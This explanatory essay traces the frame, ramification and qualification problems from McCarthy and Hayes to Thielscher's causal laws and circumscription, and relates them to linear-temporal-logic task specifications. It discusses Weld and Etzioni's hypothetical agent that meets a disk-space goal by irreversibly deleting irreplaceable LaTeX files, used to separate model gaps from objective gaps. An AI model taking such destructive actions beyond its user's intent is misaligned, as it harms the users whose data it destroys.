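# The ramification and qualification problems as limits on logical task specification

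## What are the ramification and qualification problems, and what is a logical task specification?

The ramification problem and the qualification problem are two difficulties that arise when people describe actions in a formal language so that a computer can reason about them. The ramification problem is that one change leads to others, and it is impractical to list them all in the description of the action that started them. The qualification problem is that an action that normally works can fail for an open-ended number of reasons, and nobody can list all of those either. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ran into both problems between the 1960s and the 1980s, when they tried to give machines common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic.

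A logical task specification is a formula that states what an agent, such as a robot or a program that acts on a computer, should bring about or avoid. People who write such formulas face two difficulties that resemble the ramification and qualification problems. The formula mentions a few facts, but the agent's actions change many others, and eventually a situation arises in which the author would not want the agent to follow the formula literally. To judge how far the ramification and qualification problems explain these difficulties, we need to separate whether the agent can predict what will happen from whether what happens affects how well its objective is met.

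### Fluents, actions and the frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, introduced much of the vocabulary. They wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will reach its goal. They called the complete state of the universe at one instant a situation, and conceded that nobody would ever describe one completely. A program would hold only some facts about a situation, given as the values of fluents. A fluent is a property of the world that can change over time, such as "the light is on". Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value, usually true or false.

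An action leads from one situation to another. McCarthy and Hayes wrote result(p, σ, s) for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. With that notation they could state laws such as this one, about opening a safe sf with a key k:

$$has(p,k,s) \wedge fits(k,sf) \wedge at(p,sf,s) \rightarrow open(sf,\ result(p,\ opens(sf,k),\ s))$$

In words, if a person has a key that fits the safe and is at the safe, then the safe is open after the person performs the action of opening it with that key. The conditions to the left of the arrow are preconditions, which must hold for an action to be possible or to have its usual effect. The right-hand side gives the effect. An action model describes, in laws like this one or in some other form, when an agent can do each action and what the action changes.

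The law for the safe leaves out everything that the action does not touch, and this omission leads to the frame problem: how to state concisely what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes hit it with a telephone. A person looks up a friend's number and then dials it. They could not prove that a conversation follows, because none of their premises guaranteed that the person still had the telephone after looking in the book. They patched the premise by hand, and noted that with n actions and m fluents they might need mn such patches. Thielscher, in *Challenges for Action Theories*, credits Raymond Reiter with solving the problem of writing all this down, more than two decades later. Reiter's method uses one axiom per fluent, which covers every way in which that fluent can become true or false. If none of those things has happened, the fluent keeps its value. (The computer still has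 to apply an axiom to each unchanged fluent, one by one, which costs time.)

### The ramification problem

Reiter's axioms assume that someone can list every way a fluent can change. This is easy for the position of a light switch. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) describes the indirect effects that flipping the switch can have. The flip directly changes only the switch's position, but the switch may be part of a circuit, so a light goes out. Someone in the dark room then walks into a chair, knocking it into a television set, which implodes and triggers the fire alarm.

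Everything in this story after the movement of the switch is an indirect effect, or ramification. A ramification is a change that follows from an action through other dependencies in the world and that the action's description does not list. The ramification problem is how to reason correctly about such effects when the descriptions of actions do not contain them all. In *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), Ginsberg and Smith attributed the difficulty to the fact that "it is unreasonable to explicitly record" everything that changes as agents act and time passes.

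The point where an action's effects stop is partly a matter of choice. Thielscher's informal guideline is that a single step should cover whatever happens until someone has the chance to intervene. If an onlooker could catch the chair as it falls, the damage to the television belongs to a later step and counts as a delayed effect.

### The qualification problem

The qualification problem is that an action has an immense number of preconditions. Ginsberg and Smith explain it with John McCarthy's example of starting a car. Turning the key works only if the car has fuel, a connected battery and sound wiring, and only if nobody has put a potato in the tailpipe. Drivers don't check the tailpipe, and they could hardly verify every precondition each time they want to use the car.

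A qualification is a circumstance that stops an action from being possible or from having its usual effect. *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints* (Kvarnström and Doherty, 2000) uses the word for conditions that are almost always false but can make the action fail when they are true. For example, a potato in a car's tailpipe can stop the car from starting, so the absence of a potato is strictly a precondition for starting it. But there are a great many such unlikely conditions, and anyone writing an action model will always miss some. The qualification problem is how to account for these conditions without listing them all as preconditions.

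A single event can involve both problems. If someone pushes a potato into a car's tailpipe, an indirect effect is that another action, starting the car, no longer works.

Winslett (1988) states the three classic problems as questions: which facts remain true when someone performs an action (the frame problem), which facts must change (the ramification problem), and when it is reasonable to assume that the action will succeed (the qualification problem).

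### Where the names come from

McCarthy and Hayes named the frame problem in 1969 and, in the same paper, described the qualification problem without naming it. Returning to their example of telephoning a friend, they listed seven things that could spoil the plan, including that the page with the friend's number may be missing, the caller may be blind, someone may have inked out the entry, or the friend may suddenly be incapacitated. They said they could think of as many more as they wished. They warned that their own remedy was tentative and might prove useless, but they considered "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong" an important problem for AI.

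McCarthy (1977) named the qualification problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. His example was the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, in which a party must cross a river in a boat that holds two. To solve the puzzle from its English wording, a program needs to know roughly that people who get into a boat on one shore and propel it to another shore end up there. Taken strictly, this is false, because the boat may leak or have no oars. Once those exceptions are added, a critic can demand another, and McCarthy suggested that a passing hawk might drop a cow turd into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. The aim is to state that the boat will work unless something prevents it, without specifying in advance what might. McCarthy also suspected that the frame problem was a special case of the qualification problem.

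Ginsberg and Smith wrote in 1988 that J. J. Finger had named the ramification problem, and they cited his work at Stanford, where he completed the thesis *Exploiting Constraints in Design Synthesis* in 1987. Thielscher says in a footnote that Ginsberg and Smith themselves suggested the name in its present sense. Finger inspired it, but he used "ramifications" for the logical consequences of a goal, which must be true if the goal is true, and showed how a planning program could use them to narrow its search. The effects that cause trouble in task specifications are ones that the goal neither requires nor rules out.

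### Tasks as formulas of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for sequences of states that roboticists widely use to specify what a machine should do over time. LTL and the work on actions both draw on the logician A. N. Prior. McCarthy and Hayes borrowed his operators F, for "in some future situation", and G, for "in all future situations", and LTL has operators with the same names and nearly the same meanings.

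An LTL formula is built from atomic propositions, which are basic true-or-false statements such as "the passenger is in the taxi". A labelling function, L, maps each state of the world to the set of atomic propositions that are true in it. As an agent acts, it passes through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and the corresponding sequence of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), … is the trace of that run. Whether a formula is true depends only on the trace, so two runs with the same trace satisfy the same formulas, even if they differ in ways the labels leave out. An atomic proposition is often just a fluent, but a specification may use only two atomic propositions when the state has thousands of fluents.

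Formulas combine atomic propositions with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with four temporal operators. The letters φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Operator | Name | Holds at step i of a trace when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X φ | next | φ holds at step i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at step i or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ holds at step i and at every later step |
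| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at step i or some later step, and φ holds at every step from i until then |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0. Traces are infinite in the standard definition, so a run that halts counts as one that repeats its last state forever.

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, translate several textbook tasks from reinforcement learning, the field in which agents learn by trial and error. Three of them, with the propositions spelled out, are:

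- Balance a pole on a cart and never drop it: G ¬dropped.
- Pick up a passenger, then deliver the passenger: F (picked_up ∧ F delivered).
- Reach a goal without touching a bad state on the way: ¬bad U goal.

Small differences in a formula can change the task it specifies. Without nesting, F picked_up ∧ F delivered does not fix the order of the two events. The formula ¬bad U goal forbids bad states only until the agent reaches the goal, and allows them afterward. A permanent prohibition requires F goal ∧ G ¬bad, which has two clauses, where a clause is one conjunct of a task formula.

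In most environments an agent cannot guarantee that its run will satisfy the formula, because its actions have uncertain results. The usual mathematical description of this situation is a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, and for each state and action the probabilities of the possible next states. A policy π is a rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Each policy gives some probability to every set of runs, and so to the set of runs whose traces satisfy a formula φ. An agent that maximizes the probability of satisfying φ looks for the policy that achieves

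$$\max_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(L(s_0)\,L(s_1)\,L(s_2)\ldots \models \varphi\big)$$

where the symbol ⊨ means "satisfies".

Designers more commonly give such an agent a task through a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or step, and the agent maximizes the expected total. Littman and colleagues show with a small example why one might prefer a formula. An agent can take two routes to a goal. The direct route passes through a bad state for one step. The detour avoids that state, but with probability p the agent slips into another bad state and never gets out. The designer wants the agent to maximize its chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state. That chance is 0 on the direct route and 1 − p on the detour, so the detour is better whenever p is below 1.

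Now try to express this with rewards: +1 for reaching the goal, −r for each step in a bad state, and a discount that multiplies rewards by 0.8 for each step of delay. The direct way is worth 0.64 − 0.8r. The detour is worth 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr, since an agent that is stuck forever pays r(0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 4r. The detour comes out ahead only if

$$r\,(0.8 - 4p) > 0.64\,p$$

When p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 ranks the detour first. When p = 0.3, the bracket is negative, so no penalty can do this, and raising r puts the detour further behind. The formula ¬bad U goal ranks the detour first in both cases. A reward function that tracked whether the agent had touched a bad state would also work, and Littman and colleagues in effect build one by translating a variant of the formula.

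They call specifications of this kind environment-independent because the designer can write the formula once and keep it when the probabilities change. This is an advantage over tuning penalties, but the formula covers only the propositions the designer thought to include. If the next environment contains something fragile that no proposition represents, breaking it does not affect whether a trace satisfies the unchanged formula.

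### Gaps in the action model and gaps in the objective

An agent that solves the maximization above uses an action model and an objective. The action model is the set of transition probabilities the agent assumes, which determine what it expects each action to do. The objective consists of the labelling function and the formula. A gap in the action model makes the agent predict wrongly, but even an agent that predicts an effect correctly is indifferent to it if the objective leaves it out.

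*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a case that separates the two well. A user tells a software agent to reduce disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds, but it does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of typeset documents) without backing them up to tape. If "low" is the atomic proposition that disk use is below 90%, the agent's goal is F low. If "low" is also the only atomic proposition, a run in which the agent clears out temporary files and a run in which it deletes the only copy of a dissertation can have the same trace, with some steps without "low" followed by steps with it, so both runs satisfy F low.

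The agent can cause the loss even when it knows what its actions will do. In the formal part of their paper, Weld and Etzioni make the standard assumptions of classical planning: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has fully predictable effects. They also sidestep the ramification problem by banning general laws from which indirect effects would follow and requiring each action description to list every change itself. For instance, a description of moving block A from block B to block C must list both that A is no longer on B and that the top of B is now clear, although the second fact follows from the first. They call this unpalatable but standard. An agent with such an action model predicts the loss of the LaTeX files, but F low gives it no reason to avoid the loss.

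Suppose the user had anticipated the danger and written F low ∧ G ¬lost, where "lost" is true once an irreplaceable file is gone. Suppose also that the agent's action model wrongly includes a nightly backup of the whole disk. The agent may still delete the same files because it expects them to survive in the backup. Correcting that belief would prevent this failure. If the specification were F low alone, the same correction would not change the probability of satisfying it, which is what the agent maximizes.

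The labelling function can also create a mismatch between the formula and what the user intended. If the user's definition of "lost" covers LaTeX files but omits photographs, the formula still appears to ban losing irreplaceable files, yet an agent that deletes the photographs satisfies it. The agent's model of the state may include every photograph, but the labels omit that information before the formula is evaluated.

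Qualifications divide in the same way. The classical qualification problem concerns exceptions to the action model. For example, if another program holds the deleted files open, deleting them may free no space, and an agent whose model omits this possibility will wrongly expect "low". Other exceptions concern the order itself. If every file on the disk is irreplaceable, the user would probably rather live with a full disk. Weld and Etzioni point out that it is sometimes better not to satisfy an order at all. F low contains no exception for such cases, so even an agent that foresaw all of them would still have the same objective.

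A complete objective does not make up for even a slightly faulty action model. Littman and colleagues consider an agent that can choose between two actions and whose only task is G good, to stay in a good state forever. Each action keeps the agent in the good state with some fixed probability per step. If that probability is exactly 1, the agent satisfies the formula with certainty. If it is 0.9999, the chance of lasting n steps is 0.9999ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the agent satisfies the formula with probability 0. No fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish the two cases. A tiny error in the agent's estimates can therefore lead it to choose the useless action, even though the formula captures everything the designer wants.

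The two kinds of gap also tend to be discovered in different ways. A wrong action model often produces a surprise that the agent can learn from, as when it deletes a large file and disk use does not fall. An incomplete objective may produce no surprise, because every prediction can be correct and the formula satisfied. In Weld and Etzioni's scenario, the loss is found only on inspection, after the agent has succeeded.

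## Why can't the indirect effects of actions be listed one by one?

Weld and Etzioni's action descriptions had to list indirect effects along with direct ones. Thielscher uses an electric circuit to show how quickly such lists grow. A designer who knows the whole circuit could write the list, but its length doubles with each bulb the switch controls. Much shorter descriptions exist, but they still require someone to specify what causes what.

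### Two switches and a light

The circuit has a battery, two switches and a light bulb. The fluents sw₁ and sw₂ are true when switch 1 and switch 2 are closed, and the fluent light is true when the bulb is on. A state constraint, which is a formula that holds in every possible state of the modelled world, relates the three:

$$sw_1 \wedge sw_2 \leftrightarrow light$$

Suppose switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the light is off, and someone closes switch 1. If the action's description lists only its direct effect, sw₁ becomes true and nothing else changes. The predicted state is then {sw₁, sw₂, ¬light}, which violates the constraint because both switches are closed and the light is off.

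The obvious fix is to add the light to the description. Thielscher's descriptions consist of action laws, each of which pairs a condition with the effects that follow when it holds. Closing switch 1 now needs two laws, one for when switch 2 is closed and the light comes on, and one for when switch 2 is open and the light stays off. Opening switch 1 needs two more.

Now suppose n such sub-circuits share one switch, sw₀, and each has its own second switch and bulb. A law for toggling sw₀ has to give the outcome for all n bulbs at once, and that outcome depends on the positions of all n + 1 switches. Those switches have 2ⁿ⁺¹ combinations of positions, and each combination needs its own law.

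Thielscher's alternative is to let the action laws describe only the switch and to state the dependencies separately, as what he calls causal relationships. Toggling sw₀ then takes two action laws (open becomes closed, closed becomes open) and two causal relationships for each bulb i:

- sw₀ causes lightᵢ if swᵢ
- ¬sw₀ causes ¬lightᵢ, whatever the position of swᵢ

That makes 2 action laws and 2n causal relationships.

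| Bulbs (n) | Action laws that list every effect (2ⁿ⁺¹) | Action laws plus causal relationships (2 + 2n) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 22 |
| 20 | 2,097,152 | 42 |

(Thielscher himself gives 4n causal relationships, because he also counts the 2n that apply when someone toggles one of the other switches.)

Some of this explosion comes from the format, in which every law gives a complete outcome. A language with conditional effects, such as "if switch 5 is closed, bulb 5 comes on", would need only 2n conditional effects to describe toggling sw₀. But the designer would have to copy them into the description of every other action that can move the switch, and correct all the copies whenever someone added a bulb. Thielscher similarly objects that, in the worst case, adding one constraint means redefining every exhaustive action law. With causal relationships,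 the designer can add the new ones without changing the rest.

### Why a state constraint is not enough

The constraint already connects the switches to the bulb, so it may seem that an agent could do without causal relationships. It would apply the direct effect and then change whatever else the constraint requires. The trouble is that the constraint can be satisfied in more than one way. It implies both of these formulas:

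$$sw_1 \wedge sw_2 \rightarrow light \qquad\qquad sw_1 \wedge \neg light \rightarrow \neg sw_2$$

An agent that uses the formula on the left concludes that the light comes on, while one that uses the formula on the right concludes that closing switch 1 makes switch 2 jump open. Both formulas are true in every possible state. The one on the right lets anyone who finds switch 1 closed and the light off infer that switch 2 is open, but it doesn't describe an effect of closing switch 1. McCain and Turner, in *Causal Theories of Action and Change* (1997), point out that state constraints in general rule out certain states but carry no information about causes. Thielscher, in *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing* (1995), notes that no syntactic test shows which of the two changes to prefer.

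Most things stay the same when someone acts, so a natural rule is to choose the state with the fewest changes. In this circuit the rule produces a tie, because turning on the light and opening switch 2 each change one fluent besides sw₁.

Ginsberg and Smith used a version of this rule in the possible-worlds approach they introduced in *Reasoning about action. I* (1988). Their program represents the world as a list of formulas. When an action makes a new formula true, the program deletes as few old formulas as possible while keeping the list consistent, and it never deletes protected ones such as state constraints. Winslett objects in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* that this minimizes changes to the description of the world rather than changes to the world itself.

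Her examples take place in the living room of Aunt Agatha, who has a robot servant called Tyro. Two ducts in the floor ventilate the room. An object on a duct blocks it, and the room becomes stuffy if both ducts are blocked. A newspaper lies on duct 2, and Tyro moves the television onto duct 1. If the list of formulas includes "the room is not stuffy", the possible-worlds approach gives two possible results: either the room becomes stuffy or the newspaper flies off its duct. If that formula is left out, the list still describes the same room, because the remaining formulas imply that it isn't stuffy, but the approach gives only the first result.

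The approach can also reach false conclusions. Agatha asks Tyro to put the television on either duct, then to put it on duct 1, and then to take it off duct 1. The program concludes that the television is on duct 2, because "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2" is still on its list.

Winslett's own approach compares complete states, so the choice of formulas no longer matters. One state is closer to the original than another if the fluents that differ from the original are a proper subset of those that differ in the other state. Objects can still move for no reason. When Tyro takes the television off duct 1 and puts it on the floor, her method allows six results, and in five of them some other object also moves. For example, a newspaper that flies onto the empty duct keeps it blocked, which avoids a change elsewhere. To get the single sensible result, Winslett has to add a rule that avoiding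 changes of location takes priority over avoiding changes in whether a duct is blocked or the room is stuffy.

Priorities would also settle the two-switch circuit, by preferring changes to lights over changes to switches. Thielscher shows that this remedy fails in a circuit where a switch really does move as an indirect effect. He adds a switch 3 and a relay that pulls switch 2 open when active. Switch 1 now connects to the light when up and to the relay when down, and the relay is active exactly when switch 1 is down and switch 3 is closed. At the start, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed and switch 3 is open. If someone closes switch 3, the relay should become active and open switch 2. But the constraints are equally satisfied if switch 1 flips up by itself, leaving the relay off and turning on the light. Each result moves one extra switch, so the priority doesn't favour either. Switch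 2 affects the light but is affected by the relay, and no single rank suits both roles. Thielscher concedes that three ranks would work for this circuit, but the designer would have to analyse it in depth to find them, and larger domains may need more.

Minimizing change can also rule out an outcome that might really happen. In another version of the circuit, the relay is active when switches 1 and 3 are both closed, and a detector stays on permanently once it has registered any light. Switches 2 and 3 are closed, and someone closes switch 1. The relay pulls switch 2 open, so the bulb ends up off, but it may flash before switch 2 opens. The detector may therefore end up on or off. The state with the detector on contains all the changes of the other state plus one more, so minimizing change rules it out. Thielscher concludes that the aim should be to avoid changes that nothing causes, which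 is different from keeping changes few.

### How causal laws pick out the indirect effects

A causal law is a directed statement that one change brings about another under given conditions. Thielscher writes his as "ε causes ρ if Φ", where ε and ρ each give a value for one fluent and Φ is a formula. To work out what an action does, a program keeps a state-effect pair (S, E). S is the current set of fluent values, and E is the set of effects that have occurred so far. The procedure is as follows:

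1. Apply the action law. S is now the old state with the direct effects put in, and E contains just those direct effects.
2. Look for a causal relationship that applies, meaning that ε is in E, Φ is true in S and ρ is false in S.
3. Make ρ true in S and add it to E, removing its opposite from E if it is there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S satisfies every state constraint. S is then a successor state, a possible result of the action.

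When someone closes switch 1 in the original circuit, the only relationship that applies is "sw₁ causes light if sw₂":

$$(\{sw_1, sw_2, \neg light\},\ \{sw_1\}) \;\longrightarrow\; (\{sw_1, sw_2, light\},\ \{sw_1, light\})$$

The new state satisfies the constraint, so the process stops. Switch 2 stays closed because no relationship in this circuit produces a change in switch 2.

The program needs E, the record of what has just changed, because the same intermediate state can require different repairs. For example, a spring might join two switches so that they cannot both be closed. If one switch is closed and someone closes the other, the first should spring open. The intermediate state is {sw₁, sw₂} whichever switch was closed first, so only E shows which one should open.

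Effects can also trigger further effects. In the relay circuit, closing switch 3 activates the relay, and the relay opens switch 2. The designer states these two links and doesn't have to state that switch 3 affects switch 2. If the program can apply relationships in different orders, it may find several successor states. This is how it finds both outcomes for the light detector. It may also find none, which Thielscher treats as a sign that the action has an unstated precondition.

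The designer need not write the causal relationships by hand. A program can generate them from the state constraints and a list of which fluents can directly influence which others. For the two-switch circuit, the list has two entries: switch 1 can influence the light, and switch 2 can influence the light. The program first rewrites the constraint as three conditions that must all hold:

$$(\neg sw_1 \vee \neg sw_2 \vee light) \wedge (sw_1 \vee \neg light) \wedge (sw_2 \vee \neg light)$$

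When a change violates one of these conditions, changing another fluent in that condition would repair the violation. Each ordered pair of fluents within a condition is therefore a possible cause and effect, which gives 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 candidates. The influence list allows 4 of them, two for turning the light on and two for turning it off. It rules out "sw₁ causes ¬sw₂ if ¬light", which would make switch 2 jump. The number of relationships can grow exponentially if the constraints are complicated, but it grows only linearly with the number of fluents if each constraint involves just a few fluents.

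In *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, McCain and Turner (1995) also argue that background knowledge should take the form of causal laws. Earlier theories roughly defined a ramification as a change that performing an action implies, and McCain and Turner replace "implies" with "causes". They write a law as φ ⇒ ψ and treat it as a one-way rule of inference. From ¬Alive ⇒ ¬Walking, a program can infer that a turkey that has just died is not walking, but it cannot infer that making a dead turkey walk would revive it.

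Their definition of a possible next state is short. Let S be the old state, E the explicit effects of the action, and C the set of causal laws. Then S′ is a possible next state if

$$S' = \{\,L : (S \cap S') \cup E \vdash_C L\,\}$$

where L stands for the value of a single fluent and ⊢_C means "derivable by logic and the laws in C". In words, take everything that would stay the same, add what the action explicitly does, and apply the causal laws. The result has to be exactly S′, so a change counts only if the action or a causal law accounts for it.

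McCain and Turner test this on a light that is on when two switches are in the same position. Switch 1 is down, switch 2 is up and the light is off, and someone moves switch 1 up. A state constraint allows two next states, one where the light comes on and one where switch 2 moves down, but causal laws from the switches to the light allow only the first. The second would require deriving that switch 2 is down from the light still being off and switch 1 being up, and no causal law leads from those facts to switch 2.

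McCain and Turner also prove that when state constraints replace causal laws, their definition gives the same next states as Winslett's minimal change. Causal laws can only remove states from that set, so they rule out the state in which the switch jumps but cannot add the one in which the detector registers a flash. Thielscher proves that his procedure finds every next state that McCain and Turner's definition allows, provided that no causal law has an "or" in its conclusion. It sometimes finds more, as in the detector example.

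### What the solutions take for granted

Researchers spent much of the following two decades on harder cases. Strass and Thielscher's *A general first-order solution to the ramification problem with cycles* (2013) describes circular dependencies as the most difficult. If two gear wheels interlock, turning either one turns the other, and a careless formalization can let both start turning without an outside cause. Strass and Thielscher detect such loops, add formulas that exclude these uncaused effects, and prove that the resulting axioms give exactly the effects that their definition of causal laws requires. The technical problem of deriving indirect effects is largely solved for domains that someone has described in the right terms.

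The designer still has to supply the description. Thielscher's theory begins with a fixed, finite set of fluent names, and his procedure needs constraints and an influence list over those names. He says in a footnote that nobody can expect to derive an indirect effect if the formalization contains no knowledge that hints at it. The 42 statements for a switch with 20 bulbs make the same predictions as the 2,097,152 action laws they replace. If the switch also controls a freezer that the designer didn't know about, neither description predicts that turning it off will thaw the food. Causal laws let the designer list dependencies instead of effects, which takes far fewer statements, but any dependency missing from the list still leads to wrong predictions.

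The choice of fluents also affects whether most things stay the same. Murray Shanahan's *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts an example by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which any particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. A logician can state this in one line, so it causes no technical difficulty. But someone has to decide to leave fridgeons out, and the theory of causal laws gives no guidance on that.

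### Does the program know which effects matter?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the frame problem pointed to something much deeper than a lack of good notation. His *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb.

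The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. The bomb explodes after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. Their last model, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

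Causal laws deal with part of this. A law that whatever is on the wagon moves with it would have corrected R1's prediction. With Thielscher's procedure, R1D1 would also not have had to prove that the walls stay the same color, because the procedure follows only chains of change and no chain leads from the wagon to the paint. But it would still compute every real effect for which the designers had included a fluent, which could include the turning of the wheels, the noise and the tracks on the floor.

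Dennett thinks better predictions would not be enough either. He imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before time ran out.

Which effects are relevant depends on the task. In Shanahan's encyclopedia article, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, and the shelf under the cup is now exposed, which matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could try to write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a program would need to know which features are relevant in order to recognize the context. To know that, it would need a wider context, which it would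 have to recognize in the same way, without end.

Some researchers think this is a separate problem that only shares the frame problem's name. Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) calls the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to one another. McCarthy's notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), propose keeping the term for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved, and finding another name for the general one. Shanahan describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved" and includes indirect effects among the complications that a full solution must handle. He still treats relevance as an open question for anyone who sees the mind as a program that draws inferences from stored sentences.

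Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, argued that people overlook consequences too, so a robot need not find every relevant one to count as intelligent. Fodor replied that this lets the robot stop looking but does not tell it where to stop. His reply is fair, but it does not show that no machine could decide where to stop. People make a midnight snack without considering whether opening the fridge will cause a nuclear explosion, and Dennett took this as evidence that there must be a fast way to ignore most of what one knows.

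## Why can't the preconditions of actions be listed completely?

Causal laws shorten the description of what an action changes, provided that the action works. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy imagined an argument over the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to show why it is hard to state when an action will work. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries are eaten. The expected answer is a sequence of eleven crossings. A program can find it by tracking only the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, which must go from 3, 3, 1 to 0, 0, 0.

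McCarthy imagines giving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing on a bridge. The puzzle mentions no bridge but doesn't rule one out. If the puzzler excludes bridges, this "inventive dunce" proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When the dunce hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak or lack oars. Once the puzzler rules out those problems, the dunce suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

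The puzzle excludes neither the bridge nor the leak. The dunce offers the bridge as a way to reach the goal and the leak as an obstacle to it. Only the leak is a qualification in the strict sense, since it is an exception to a rule about what rowing achieves. But McCarthy wanted one method for both, because in each case a sensible listener assumes that the unmentioned thing does not exist.

John McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle that the boat is the only way across the river and that nothing can go wrong with it. People solve the puzzle without being told this, and the only watertight wording might be an English version of the formal one, which describes each state with three numbers. Whoever wrote that would already have done the reasoning that the program was meant to do.

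### Why the list of exceptions keeps growing

A designer could instead try to add preconditions to the rule about boats, such as that the oars are unbroken and fit the rowlocks. McCarthy observes that such additions make the rule almost impossible to apply and still leave it incomplete.

Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties with an action's preconditions. The designer's language may be unable to express some obstacles, there may be too many obstacles to write down, and there may be too many for a computer to check before each action. Language models can now help write the list. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) used one to suggest the hidden preconditions of everyday tasks, and their planner produced more valid plans in simulation than a planner without this step. The suggestions make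 the list longer and more useful, but they don't show that it is complete.

Exceptions can also have exceptions. In one of Ginsberg and Smith's examples, the rule is that a robot cannot move a block to a place that another block occupies. The rule fails if the two blocks are connected like a dumbbell, because the block in the way moves off as the other arrives. It holds again if a third block stands behind the dumbbell and stops it. Whoever writes the rule has to anticipate the indirect effects of the move, so the exceptions multiply as the indirect effects do.

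Suppose the designer has thought of the potato and makes "no potato in the tailpipe" an ordinary precondition for starting the car. The agent must then inspect the tailpipe before it can plan on the car starting. Thielscher points out in *The Qualification Problem* (2001) that even an inspection would not be enough, because the pipe could become clogged while the driver walks to the door and sits down. If the designer leaves the condition out, the agent will expect the car to start even after seeing the potato. The agent needs a condition that it can take for granted until it has a reason not to.

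### Assuming that nothing is wrong

In ordinary logic, a proof from a set of premises is still a proof after someone adds another premise, so new information never removes a conclusion. This property is called monotonicity. An agent needs non-monotonic reasoning to expect a car to start and then drop that expectation when it learns there is a potato in the tailpipe.

McCarthy proposed circumscription, which assumes that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts. Let A(P) be the facts, which mention a property P, and let A(Φ) be the same facts with Φ in place of P. Circumscribing P means adding the following formula for every property Φ:

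$$\big[A(\Phi) \wedge \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x))\big] \rightarrow \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x))$$

In words, if Φ fits the facts and covers only things that P covers, then it covers all of them, so no property narrower than P fits the facts.

For example, suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. The property "is A, B or C" satisfies these facts and is true only of blocks, so the formula implies that A, B and C are the only blocks. If someone adds that D is a block, this conclusion no longer follows. If we know only that A or B is a block, circumscription implies that there is only one block, but not which one.

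To apply circumscription to the rule that a boat works unless something prevents it, McCarthy treated obstacles as things. Circumscribing "prevents" then leads to the conclusion that nothing prevents the boat from working, unless an obstacle follows from the facts. He conceded that the rule looks empty, since it seems to mean only that a tool can be used unless it can't, but he argued that it still suggests forming a plan to use the tool.

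McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, used a more general predicate, *ab*, for "abnormal". Everything is abnormal in some way, so he applied the predicate to particular aspects of a thing. A penguin is an abnormal bird in that it can't fly, but a program can still assume that it has feathers.

Thielscher's example of this method is a robot, Robbie, that stacks toy blocks. Move(r, u, v, w) is the action in which robot r moves block u from v to w, and Poss means that an action is possible in situation s. The textbook axiom is:

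$$Poss(Move(r,u,v,w),s) \leftrightarrow u \neq w \wedge v \neq w \wedge Clear(u,s) \wedge On(u,v,s) \wedge Clear(w,s)$$

According to this axiom, Robbie can always move a block if the block is where Robbie thinks it is and nothing is on top of the block or its destination. If the gripper jams, the observation that Robbie could not move the block contradicts the axiom. Thielscher therefore adds two conditions to the right-hand side:

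$$\ldots \wedge \neg Ab(Movable(u),s) \wedge \neg Ab(Functioning(Gripper\text{-}of(r)),s)$$

These cover every reason why the block might not be movable or the gripper might not work, including reasons that nobody has thought of. The designer can still add known reasons one at a time, such as glue:

$$GluedToTable(x,s) \rightarrow Ab(Movable(x),s)$$

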